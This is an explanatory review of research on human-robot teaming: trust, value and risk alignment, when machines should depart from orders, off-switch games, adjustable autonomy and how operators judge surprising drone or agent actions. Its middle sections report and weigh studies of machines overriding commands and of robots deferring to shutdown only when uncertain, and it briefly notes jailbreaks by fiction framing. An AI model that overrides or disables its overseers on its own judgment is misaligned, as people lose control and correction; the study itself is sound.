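Case studies can show that skill and good intentions don't always go together, but not how often this happens, since people tend to remember and study the most dramatic events. Most case studies also concern humans. The patrol experiment by Kox and colleagues gives the idea some support, because the guide's deliberate risk hurt its benevolence ratings more than an error did, while its ability ratings were similar. But the danger was the same on both missions, so the experiment can't show whether greater danger would have widened the gap in benevolence ratings.

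### Trading health against time

Two experts who tried the NASA scenarios in advance wanted to adjust the planner to give more weight to factors such as crosswinds or airport facilities when they thought these mattered. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that learns such preferences by watching a person's actions.

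Participants took a simulated soldier through 40 sites in a town where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a drone estimated the chance of a gunman. The robot then recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first. Sending the vehicle took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health by five points. The participant made the final choice, so this robot had less freedom than the scout.

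The robot compared its options with a weighted sum:

cost = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who cares only about time, to 1, for someone who cares only about health. In a simulation of the same task, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the loss from an unprotected encounter at 10 units of health and the loss from sending the vehicle at 10 units of time. If p is the chance of a gunman, going straight in has an expected cost of 10wp, and sending the vehicle costs 10(1 − w). Sending the vehicle is therefore better when

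p > (1 − w) ÷ w

Suppose the drone reports a 40% chance of a gunman to two soldiers with different weights.

| | Cautious soldier (w = 0.8) | Bold soldier (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of going straight in | 10 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Cost of sending the vehicle | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Better choice | Send the vehicle | Go straight in |
| Sends the vehicle if the chance exceeds | 25% | 67% |

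Both soldiers believe the drone, and neither has made a mistake, but if the robot recommends going straight in, the bold soldier will find the advice sensible and the cautious one will find it reckless. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because at w = 0.5 the threshold is 100%. With these penalties, the robot would recommend sending the vehicle only if a gunman was certain to be there.

### How the robot learns a person's weighting

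The robot starts with a belief about how likely each value of w is, and updates it after every choice the person makes. It assumes that people sometimes follow advice simply because they trust it, and otherwise decide for themselves, usually but not always choosing the option that costs them less. If t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would have picked the recommended option by themselves, then

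chance of following the advice = t + (1 − t) × q

Suppose the robot thinks its partner is equally likely to be the cautious or the bold soldier, and recommends going straight in at the 40% site. With the settings from the simulation, a cautious soldier deciding alone would send the vehicle about 77% of the time, and a bold one about 17%. If the partner rejects the advice and sends the vehicle, the robot should now think:

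chance of a cautious partner = 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.17) ≈ 82%

If the partner instead follows the advice and t is 0.5, the chance that the partner is cautious falls only from 50% to 40%. The robot learns less from agreement because a trusting person might have agreed anyway. A person with complete trust would follow every recommendation and teach the robot nothing about their priorities. Overtrust could therefore leave a robot with the wrong weighting indefinitely.

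### What adapting did to trust

Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. One kept a fixed weighting and assumed the person shared it. Another learned the person's weighting and used it to predict their behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weighting. The adaptive version adopted the person's weighting. Each participant completed a mission with each version.

In one experiment, with 30 students, the robot started from a good estimate based on earlier participants, who mostly put health first. In the other, with 24 students, it had no such information.

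| | Fixed | Learned but kept its own | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 100), good starting estimate | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Average trust (0 to 100), no starting estimate | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Advice followed (of 40), good starting estimate | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Advice followed (of 40), no starting estimate | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Adapting to each person's priorities raised trust only when the robot began without a good estimate of them. A well-chosen fixed weighting worked just as well for these students, who were all from one university and probably had similar priorities. A more varied group might have gained more from a robot that adapted.

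When the robot had a good starting estimate, participants were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the fixed one in future (3.7 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suspect this was because the adaptive robot seemed less predictable. Participants' trust ratings and choices during the mission showed no such difference.

Understanding a person's priorities without acting on them did not increase trust, but it can still help people and robots work together. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), people stacking cups with a robot preferred a stable tower with a guaranteed reward to an unstable one with a higher expected reward. A robot that assumed they would maximise expected reward reached for the wrong cup and got in their way, while one that allowed for their caution predicted their choices more accurately.

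The adaptive robot did not significantly improve mission results, even when the researchers scored them by each participant's own priorities. Participants could see the drone's estimate and usually had enough information to decide well alone. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been approval of a robot that agreed with them.

The simulation suggests that mismatched priorities matter more when danger is common. When a cautious simulated person worked with a bold robot, trust fell sharply if 70% of sites contained a gunman but stayed fairly high if only 30% did. The experiments with people can't confirm this, because about 58% of the sites contained a gunman on every mission.

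In one case the simulated person had very little trust in a robot that shared its priorities. Both were extremely cautious, and gunmen were rare, so the robot kept sending a vehicle that turned out to be unnecessary. The simulation counted advice as a failure whenever the other option would have turned out even slightly better, whereas a real person who hardly cared about time would probably forgive a wasted 15 seconds.

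### Whose appetite for risk?

A robot that knows how much a soldier values health and time may still take gambles the soldier would refuse. Suppose one route takes two extra hours, while another has an even chance of taking no extra time or four extra hours. The average delay is the same, so the weighted sum is the same for both routes. Many people would still prefer the certain delay. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) calls this kind of preference a "risk attitude". People can have different risk attitudes even when they agree about the probabilities and the value of each outcome.

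Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three rules, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, for an agent that takes risks on someone's behalf. The agent could defer to that person's risk attitude, follow a required standard, or use any attitude within reasonable limits. They find deference most plausible for a machine that represents its user, such as an assistant that sends emails in the user's name. For a machine more like a tool, developers could offer several tested settings, much as investment firms offer conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. A platoon could then choose a scout with a known level of caution, and no setting would be reckless.

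Their example of a financial adviser shows why someone may object to a risk even when it turns out well. The adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about the money, but she has a complaint if she also minds others gambling with her savings. A soldier who arrives safely by the short track could have the same complaint about the scout.

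The organisation may reasonably want the machine to take more risk than the operator does. Thoma calls the question of whose perspective a machine should take the "moral proxy problem" (*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, 2022). She also explains that the best choice can depend on whether we look at one decision alone or at many together (*How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, LSE, 2021).

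Suppose a shortcut has an even chance of saving two hours or losing one. A soldier might refuse it if losing an hour would mean being out after dark. An army whose robots took the shortcut on 1,000 such patrols could expect to save about 500 hours, with almost no chance of losing time overall. That is a good reason for the army to prefer the shortcut if only time is at stake. The reason is weaker if a soldier sometimes loses a leg, because the army can spread that loss over many patrols but the injured soldier can't.

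Matching the robot's appetite for risk to the operator's makes most sense when the operator is also the person in danger, as in the search task. If the operator is at a safe distance, a robot that learned from their choices would take the operator's preferred level of risk with other people's safety. The organisation could then cap the risk and let anyone exposed to the danger ask for more caution, similar to the stop-work rules for human workers.

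People in a group may have different attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that someone who chooses for several people, or for a person whose attitude is unknown, should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. A scout choosing for two soldiers would then adopt the more cautious soldier's attitude, as long as it was reasonable. But delay can also hurt people, such as troops waiting for supplies, so a cautious route may only move the danger to someone else.

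### Cautious and bold humans

Little research seems to compare cautious and bold machines with equally cautious and bold humans. Bhat and colleagues gave every participant a machine adviser, so their results can't show whether a human with the wrong priorities would have lost as much trust.

An older military navigation experiment by Lyons and Stokes compared a human adviser with an automated tool at different levels of risk. People relied more on the tool when an attack was more likely. But the human adviser gave no reasons and, at high risk, always contradicted the record of past attacks. People may have rejected the human's advice because it looked wrong, rather than because they preferred machines in dangerous situations.

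Fabre and colleagues' landing experiment tested how a bold captain influenced student pilots, but not whether the students would have followed software that recommended the same landings.

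## When should a machine depart from its instructions?

People's reactions are not enough to determine when a machine should depart from its instructions, because people may accept a mistaken departure and resent a correct one. Researchers have studied this question using mathematical models of obedience, simulations of machines that reject goals, and comparisons with guide dogs.

### Treating orders as evidence

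A robot that always obeys cannot do better than the person giving the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a robot could do better by treating each order as evidence of what the person wants (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017).

In their model, the person and the robot have the same goal, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, like the sum of health and time in the search task. For a scout, the features might be speed and safety.

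At each step, the person orders an action, usually the most valuable one. They sometimes make mistakes, but they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier cares mainly about either safety or speed, and the robot starts with no idea which. The soldier orders the route that suits those priorities 80% of the time. After four orders to take the safer route and one to take the faster, the odds that the soldier puts safety first are

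(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64 to 1

The robot should therefore treat the fifth order as a mistake and take the safer route. Once it has worked out the soldier's priorities, it will choose the better route every time, while a robot that obeys every order will choose it only 80% of the time.

Milli and colleagues call a robot's average gain over following orders the *autonomy advantage*. A robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, because obeying is always one of its options and it chooses the option with the highest expected value. It does no better only if the person never makes mistakes, because then the robot can be certain that the ordered action is best.

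In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned what the person wanted, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot could eventually gain by departing from orders. But it also took longer to learn, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

### When the robot's model is wrong

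The proof depends on the robot's model including the features that matter. Suppose the soldier ordered the faster route the fifth time because that route overlooks a road used by enemy vehicles, but the robot's model covers only speed and safety. The robot will still calculate the odds as 64 to 1 and overrule a correct order.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models of what a person cares about had too few features or too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what an operator cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

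How the robot estimates the weights also matters. One method chooses the weights that make the person's past orders most likely. A robot using this method will follow the person's first order if any set of weights could make that order the best choice. Its decisions don't depend on a guess about how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best robot needs such a guess, and a wrong guess can change what it does.

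This early obedience provides a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first order it received. A robot with the right features would nearly always have done so. If the check often fails, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

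Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models of people remain unreliable. The paper's model leaves out two things that matter in a team, the trust a robot can lose by disobeying and the option of asking the person what they meant.

### How sure should the machine be?

A simple calculation can include the cost to trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deviation gains 10 points compared with following the instruction if it is right, and loses 40 if it is wrong. If p is the machine's chance of being right, deviating is worth on average

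10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

If a mistake loses four times as much as a success gains, a machine should depart from its instructions only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, because only then is the expected gain above zero. A machine that is 70% likely to be right should still follow its instructions.

Suppose every deviation also loses 5 points of trust, since even a well-justified one can unsettle an operator, as in the firefighting game. Deviating is then worth 50p − 45, and the threshold rises to 90%. If only the wrong deviations lose trust, the threshold is about 82%. A machine whose explanations preserve trust after sound decisions could therefore justify acting on its own more often.

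The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the deviation would gain 360 points, perhaps by saving a life, the calculation favours it even when the machine is only slightly more than 11% sure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues against this kind of reasoning, on the grounds that acting without authorisation can't merely carry a penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. Otherwise, a machine that overestimated the benefit could justify almost any deviation.

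Designers can meet this objection by ruling out some actions and applying the threshold only to the rest. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an organisation's policy determine which actions count as high-impact, so that the machine doesn't have to guess. A platoon could forbid its scout to enter a marked minefield, however much time the scout expected to save.

### Asking first

If the scout can ask the soldier, it has a third option. Suppose the soldier always answers correctly and an approved change doesn't reduce trust. Asking then gains the team 10 points if the deviation is right and nothing if it is wrong, so it is worth 10p minus the points lost to the delay.

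| Cost of the delay | Follow the instruction | Ask | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 20% | Above 20% | Never |
| 7 | Below 70% | 70% to 95% | Above 95% |
| More than 9 | Below 90% | Never | Above 90% |

If the delay from asking loses 7 points, a machine that is 97% sure gains 3.5 points on average by acting alone and 2.7 by asking. Acting alone loses 5 points in trust, so it can be better only if the delay loses more than 5. This is true even for a machine that is certain, because it still has to compare those two losses.

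A scout that can reach the soldier in seconds should therefore ask, even if it is almost certain that the short track is better. If it can't reach the soldier and can't wait, it has to choose between obeying and acting alone, and the 90% threshold applies again.

People also give wrong answers. If the soldier is wrong one time in ten and the delay counts as a loss of 7, asking is best only between about 85% and 92%. Below that range the scout should keep to the route, and above it the scout should act without asking.

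*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the general form of this reasoning, using an assistant that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. The program estimated the chance that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing below one threshold, acted above a higher one, and asked the user in between. The thresholds could move with the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before acting. It can act with less certainty when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse then.

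The scout is also asking the soldier for a decision, as well as for facts. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models recognise the limits of what a user has authorised, treats asking for permission and requesting missing information as separate choices, alongside acting and refusing. The soldier probably knows less than the scout about where the explosives are, but only the soldier can say how much extra danger they will accept to arrive by dark.

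### When nobody answers

When a machine asks a person to decide, it is hard to know beforehand how much the wait will disrupt the team, because the person may not reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for the researchers' own group. In an early version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. As a result, one assistant mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

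They solved this by planning a sequence of steps. An assistant might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and decide alone only as a last resort. Postponing had drawbacks, but it allowed time for a better decision. The scout could similarly stop in cover for a minute before the turn, if stopping there was safe. The researchers calculated the best sequence from the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, and the increasing harm from waiting.

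An operator who supervises several machines can answer only one at a time, so each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person and can also search for the answer themselves. Wang, Liu and Wang found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. They also proved that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases.

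The right threshold for one robot scout may depend on what the other scouts need. A question that barely disturbs a soldier on a quiet patrol could delay a more urgent one when five scouts report to that soldier.

### What guide dogs can teach machine designers

A guide dog usually obeys its handler but will refuse to step into the road if a car is coming. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that machine teammates need the same ability. The paper describes five stages a machine would go through, based on earlier work with Peter Stone.

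1. **Global objectives:** it has standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives:** it works out what the handler wants now, such as reaching a shop.
3. **Plan recognition:** it infers how the handler means to get there.
4. **Consistency check:** it tests whether that plan fits both kinds of objective.
5. **Mediation:** if there is a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

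Plan recognition lets a machine object before the danger is close. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but see that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It can then suggest another route while there is still time to discuss it.

The model also applies when nobody is in danger. Mirsky and Stone give the example of an intelligent cane that directs its user around a blocked path in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021). In both cases, the machine departs from the command in order to serve the handler's own aims.

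The scout's shortcut doesn't fit this model well. A guide dog sets aside the handler's immediate goal to protect a standing goal, whereas the scout gives up some of the soldier's safety to arrive on time. The consistency check would reveal the conflict between safety and the deadline, but not which should take priority. At the mediation stage, the scout would have good grounds to suggest the short track, but much weaker grounds to take it unasked.

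Mirsky also describes what disobedience would look like at six levels of agency.

| Level | What the machine can do | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Repeats a fixed routine | None, though a fault may look like it |
| 1: support | Makes suggestions | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user dismissed the change |
| 2: occasional | Does well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its way |
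| 3: limited | Works alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects bleeding |
| 4: full, within limits | Works alone, but people can override it | A warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to move explosives away from a fire |
| 5: full | Works without human oversight | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

A guide dog that refuses to move is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is briefly at level 3. The scout is closest to level 4, because it chooses its own path within an agreed route and the soldier can call it back.

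A higher level of disobedience isn't necessarily better. At level 5, disobeying means rejecting the mission itself, yet Mirsky wants research to start with machines that stay committed to a mission they fully share with their human teammates. The grammar checker is also a doubtful example, because Mirsky says elsewhere that the user of a support tool should make the final decision.

Mirsky finds that overrides are most common in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors give immediate feedback. In surgery, teaching or mental health care, goals are harder to infer and mistakes may take longer to show, so designers tend to favour compliance. The scout is navigating, but its hardest decision, how much danger to accept to save an hour, is more like the decisions in those other fields.

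### Can a cautious machine get stuck?

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a mathematical game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either carries it out or blocks it, in which case nothing changes. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one.

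In Hornig and Mirsky's game, the follower's best strategy is to obey the leader unless the action is harmful. But the game has *safety traps*, situations from which no safe series of actions reaches the goal. In a trap, the leader keeps proposing actions and the follower keeps earning points by blocking the harmful ones, so the follower would prefer to be there. Hornig and Mirsky argue that a leader who plays well can prevent this, so the pair will reach the goal if a safe path exists.

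The result depends on the follower always recognising harm and on its surroundings never changing. It also doesn't apply to the scout's decision, because the follower can only stop an action, not choose another. The game does show why designers shouldn't reward a machine only for preventing harm, since a scout with that incentive might halt at every doubtful patch of ground and never reach the ridge.

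### Disobedience or malfunction?

Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. In their view, a machine must have some understanding of an instruction to disobey it. A factory arm that stops because its motor has failed is not disobeying, and neither is a robot scout that wanders off its route because its map is corrupt.

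Mirsky accepts this point, so the lowest level in the table has no real disobedience. The point matters in practice because a machine can report a departure only if it can compare its actions with its instructions. Without a representation of the agreed route, the scout couldn't ask to leave it or explain why it had. Understanding the instruction may not be enough either, because a robot that doesn't know the reason for the route can't judge whether that reason still applies.

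### How often should a machine insist?

A machine that objects to an order must decide what to do if the person repeats it. In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues simulated five drones that sprayed herbicide on invasive plants. The spray killed everything within one square of the drone, including endangered plants. When a drone's target was close to an endangered plant, the drone objected, gave its reason and suggested other targets if it could. The simulated operator either accepted the objection or repeated the order, in which case the drone either gave in or refused for good.

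The researchers varied how often the operator rejected objections and how often the drones gave in. More persistent drones saved more endangered plants but left more invasive ones alive. Going from drones that always gave in to drones that never did changed both results by about 20 percentage points. Varying the operator's rejection rate changed them by about 60 points, because a drone's persistence mattered only when the operator had rejected its objection.

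Persistence improved the score when saving endangered plants counted for twice as much as removing invasive ones, and lowered the score when the weights were reversed. With equal weights, persistence hardly mattered. A drone would therefore need information about the mission's real priorities, and about how firm its operator was, to choose the best rate of rebellion.

But these drones gave in at random, with a fixed probability, regardless of whether a spray would kill one endangered plant or five. A drone that assessed each case could probably do better. It might insist when the operator had missed something serious and give in when the harm was small. The experiment shows that persistence can do harm or good, but it didn't test good judgement about when to persist.

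### What if the machine is wrongly confident?

All of these thresholds hold only if the machine's confidence is accurate. In the earlier example, a scout that is 95% sure expects to gain 2.5 points by deviating alone. If it is right in only 80% of such cases, it loses 5 points on average. This is worse than ordinary error because a machine that deviates only when very confident will do so in the cases where it has most overestimated its chances.

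A machine's confidence also affects whether it will let people correct it. Researchers study this with the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot designed to serve that person's preferences will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

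Designers can test a machine scout's confidence against its results. A scout that reports 95% confidence in each of 200 recorded situations should be right in about 190. Designers can also raise the confidence it needs before departing from an instruction, make it obey during a trial period, or have it ask whenever conditions differ from those in its tests. All of these measures could still miss a consideration that the designers overlooked and the tests didn't cover.

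Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee deference, either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, as the soldier and the scout do. The machine may then have good reason to act without waiting for the person, even if the person is perfectly rational. According to the paper, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less.

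### What if every machine makes the same mistake?

A hundred robots with the same software may all misjudge the same situation, whereas a hundred human scouts will misjudge different situations for different reasons. Suppose each scout, human or robot, has a 10% chance of being wrong when it departs from its instructions. If their errors are independent, about ten of the hundred will be wrong, and almost never more than twenty. If the scouts are identical robots facing the same conditions, there is a 10% chance that all hundred will be wrong.

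If we leave out trust, the payoffs used earlier give an average gain of 500 points in both cases. But the identical robots could lose 4,000 points at once. An army might withstand ten failed patrols but not a hundred, so a threshold that suits one robot can be too low for a fleet.

A single machine can also repeat a mistake that looks harmless each time. One of the meeting assistants that Scerri and colleagues built postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but the rule didn't account for the cumulative nuisance of repeated delays.

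Uniformity also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault in one robot can correct it in all of them. An organisation could let a few robots make a new kind of deviation, review the results and only then allow it for the rest. It could also limit how many times a robot may deviate before a person reviews the pattern. Both measures work best when failures appear quickly. If a bad short cut causes no accident for months, the whole fleet may have adopted it before anyone notices the problem.

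### Does permission to deviate weaken human authority?

Other people make plans that depend on a machine following its orders. In the riverbed experiment, the helicopter pilot was working from the same plan as the robot. If machines may depart from a plan whenever they expect a benefit, nobody can rely on the plan, and orders from the person in charge may become optional in practice.

A machine that is allowed to override instructions for a good enough reason could also be talked into overriding its own safeguards. Mirsky notes that people already get language models to bypass their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. Such a machine would therefore need a second layer of protection.

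One reply is to let people overrule the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that the user can often insist if they accept liability for the result. Under this proposal, users could overrule a refusal meant to protect themselves, but not one meant to protect bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk.

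The scheme isn't entirely consistent. It generally lets users accept danger to themselves, yet its authors say a blind person shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. Perhaps the difference is that the handler can't see the car, while a surgeon who chooses a risky procedure knows the danger. The scheme also lets users overrule a refusal to do something unethical, such as sending fraudulent emails, although the victims, like the bystanders, haven't consented.

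Another reply is that a rule can stay in force despite exceptions if somebody examines them. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish a driverless taxi that speeds to save time from one that speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The institution would penalise the first and excuse the second, and the speed limit would stay in force. If a machine openly broke a rule because the rule was bad, the institution would still penalise the violation but would record the case as a reason to consider reform. The penalty could be a fine or a claim against the manufacturer, so it need not fall on the machine.

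Neither reply helps much at the moment of decision. A soldier who learns of the turn when the scout is already on the short track has little time to overrule it, and a later inquiry can't undo an explosion. People therefore have to exercise much of their authority beforehand, by limiting what the machine may decide. The meeting assistants eventually let users set such limits by forbidding or requiring particular actions. An officer could give the scout the same one-sided authority that stop-work rules give human workers.

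## How can operators tell a justified surprise from a fault?

Even when a machine stays within limits set in advance, the operator still has to judge during the mission whether an unexpected action is a better way to reach the goal or a fault. The two can look the same from a cockpit or from ten metres behind the machine on a dark track.

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls that a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into something like a dog handler. His instinct as a test pilot was to stop when an aircraft did something unexpected. That makes sense for older machines, because a conventional drone that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed list of actions, and anything else it does is a fault. The software in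 the new aircraft searches for its own solutions, so its behaviour can be unexpected but correct.

If one corner of a drone's patrol area becomes unavailable, the operator might expect the drone to fly along the new boundary, but it might cut across the area to cover more ground. Search thinks operators should expect such surprises and judge them on their merits. He thinks no current Air Force guidance teaches them how, and that a manual telling crews only to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help.

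His examples of correct surprises are hypothetical, and the one surprise he describes from a real flight was a mistake. The first time the software flew one of these aircraft, it had to hold its altitude and airspeed and decide which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn. Search then put the aircraft on a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

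### How likely is a fault?

As an invented example, suppose a drone makes an unexpected turn on 50 of 1,000 patrols over areas like those in its training, and that 40 of the turns are justified and 10 are caused by faults. An operator who sees such a turn and knows only these rates should put the chance of a fault at 20%. Over an oddly shaped area, the drone might make 80 unexpected turns, 60 of them caused by faults. The chance of a fault would then be 75%, even though the turn could look identical to the operator.

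Even a small chance of a fault can justify stepping in. If overriding a good turn loses 1 point, allowing a faulty one loses 20, and p is the chance of a fault, the operator should override when

20p > 1 − p

This is true whenever p is above about 5%. At 20%, the operator should override the turn, even though four out of five such turns are sound. Over an empty sea, where a faulty turn might lose only 2 points, the threshold rises to 33%, so the operator should let the drone continue. A test pilot's instinct to stop is reasonable near other aircraft, and an operator who judges surprising turns on their merits will often override them.

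Search proposes a manual that would give operators numbers of this kind for any aircraft that runs the same software. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in an F-16 might struggle to switch to stealth missions in a B-2, whereas software trained for close air support over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support over an area of another shape. The manual would therefore rate tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release by how hard they are for the machine, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in training.

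Search calls for replacing intuition with measured probabilities where possible. Simulators could show how reliably the software performs each task, but operators would have to consider whether its sensors work as well in combat as in training.

The manual would also account for the operator's attention. Someone supervising patrols over fixed areas might manage hundreds of drones, while a pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter might have time for one command every five minutes. Search would rate a task as harder for the machine if the task needed commands more often than the operator could give them.

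With human wingmen, commanders can rely on what a reasonable person would assume or what the training school taught. Software may lack that shared understanding, and its experience is a less certain guide to how it will act. Search points out that a machine with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make an error because of a bug in its latest update.

That is also a problem for his probabilities. If a drone completes 300 simulated patrols without a fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after a major update the engineers may have to start counting again. A general fault rate also doesn't explain why the drone made a particular turn. The operator needs to know what the drone detected, and a timely explanation helps only if it is true.

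### Why pilots take over

Flight tests of a light aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board suggest that a record of how often people take control does not show how often a machine went wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers went back over recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the autonomous system at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation had required. In this account, the pilot takes over when the required trust exceeds the actual trust, much as in Mayer and colleagues' rule about trust and perceived risk.

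Taxiing required little trust, but the pilot sometimes took over out of impatience because the system accelerated and braked more gently than a human would. The engineers considered this slow taxiing correct.

During take-off, pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengages the system. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, they became tense and distrustful, as if the system had a fault, even when the movement was safe. Landing required the most trust. In level flight, trust grew slowly as the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots did.

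Knowing that the system had finer control did not always make the pilots more willing to accept its actions. In some tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was.

These observations are plausible, but the trust estimates are weak evidence. Only five people made the estimates, long after the flights, and most of the researchers worked for the company developing the system. The five also based their estimates partly on when the pilot had taken over, so the estimates can't independently explain why the pilot took over.

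Early mistakes may affect how operators interpret later surprises. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four drones against enemy air defences, some of which were decoys. The drones' combined sensor data gave each possible target a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

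On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.8 on missions that began with good recommendations and 2.4 on missions that began with bad ones. A change in accuracy partway through made no significant difference. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of the mission, but not for the next one.

If a drone's early performance affects how much operators trust it later, an operator whose drone starts badly may mistake a clever detour for another fault, and one whose drone starts well may overlook a real fault. But the mission that began well also had more good recommendations overall (three out of five) than the one that began badly (two out of five), which could explain part of the difference. The paper's schedule of missions also contradicts its description of two of them.

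Participants in the simulator always found out who was right, but operators often do not. An operator who overrides an unexpected turn usually never learns whether it would have worked, so someone who overrides every surprise could go on believing that they were all faults. Replaying the overridden turns in a simulator afterwards would give operators some of this feedback.

### Watching instead of approving

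Far more people now supervise software agents than autonomous aircraft, and the companies that run the agents can see what those people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent act without asking.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
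|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed, which is close to what Search recommends for drone operators. But unhappy users may have quit before becoming experienced, and those who stayed may have given the agent harder tasks. We also can't tell from the figures whether users interrupted at the right moments.

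Many interruptions had little to do with faults. The company's own AI classified the reasons and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. Like the pilot on the taxiway, some of these users took over from a machine that was working properly.

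The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. An agent that stops when it is unsure saves its user from working out whether the next step is a mistake, though it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

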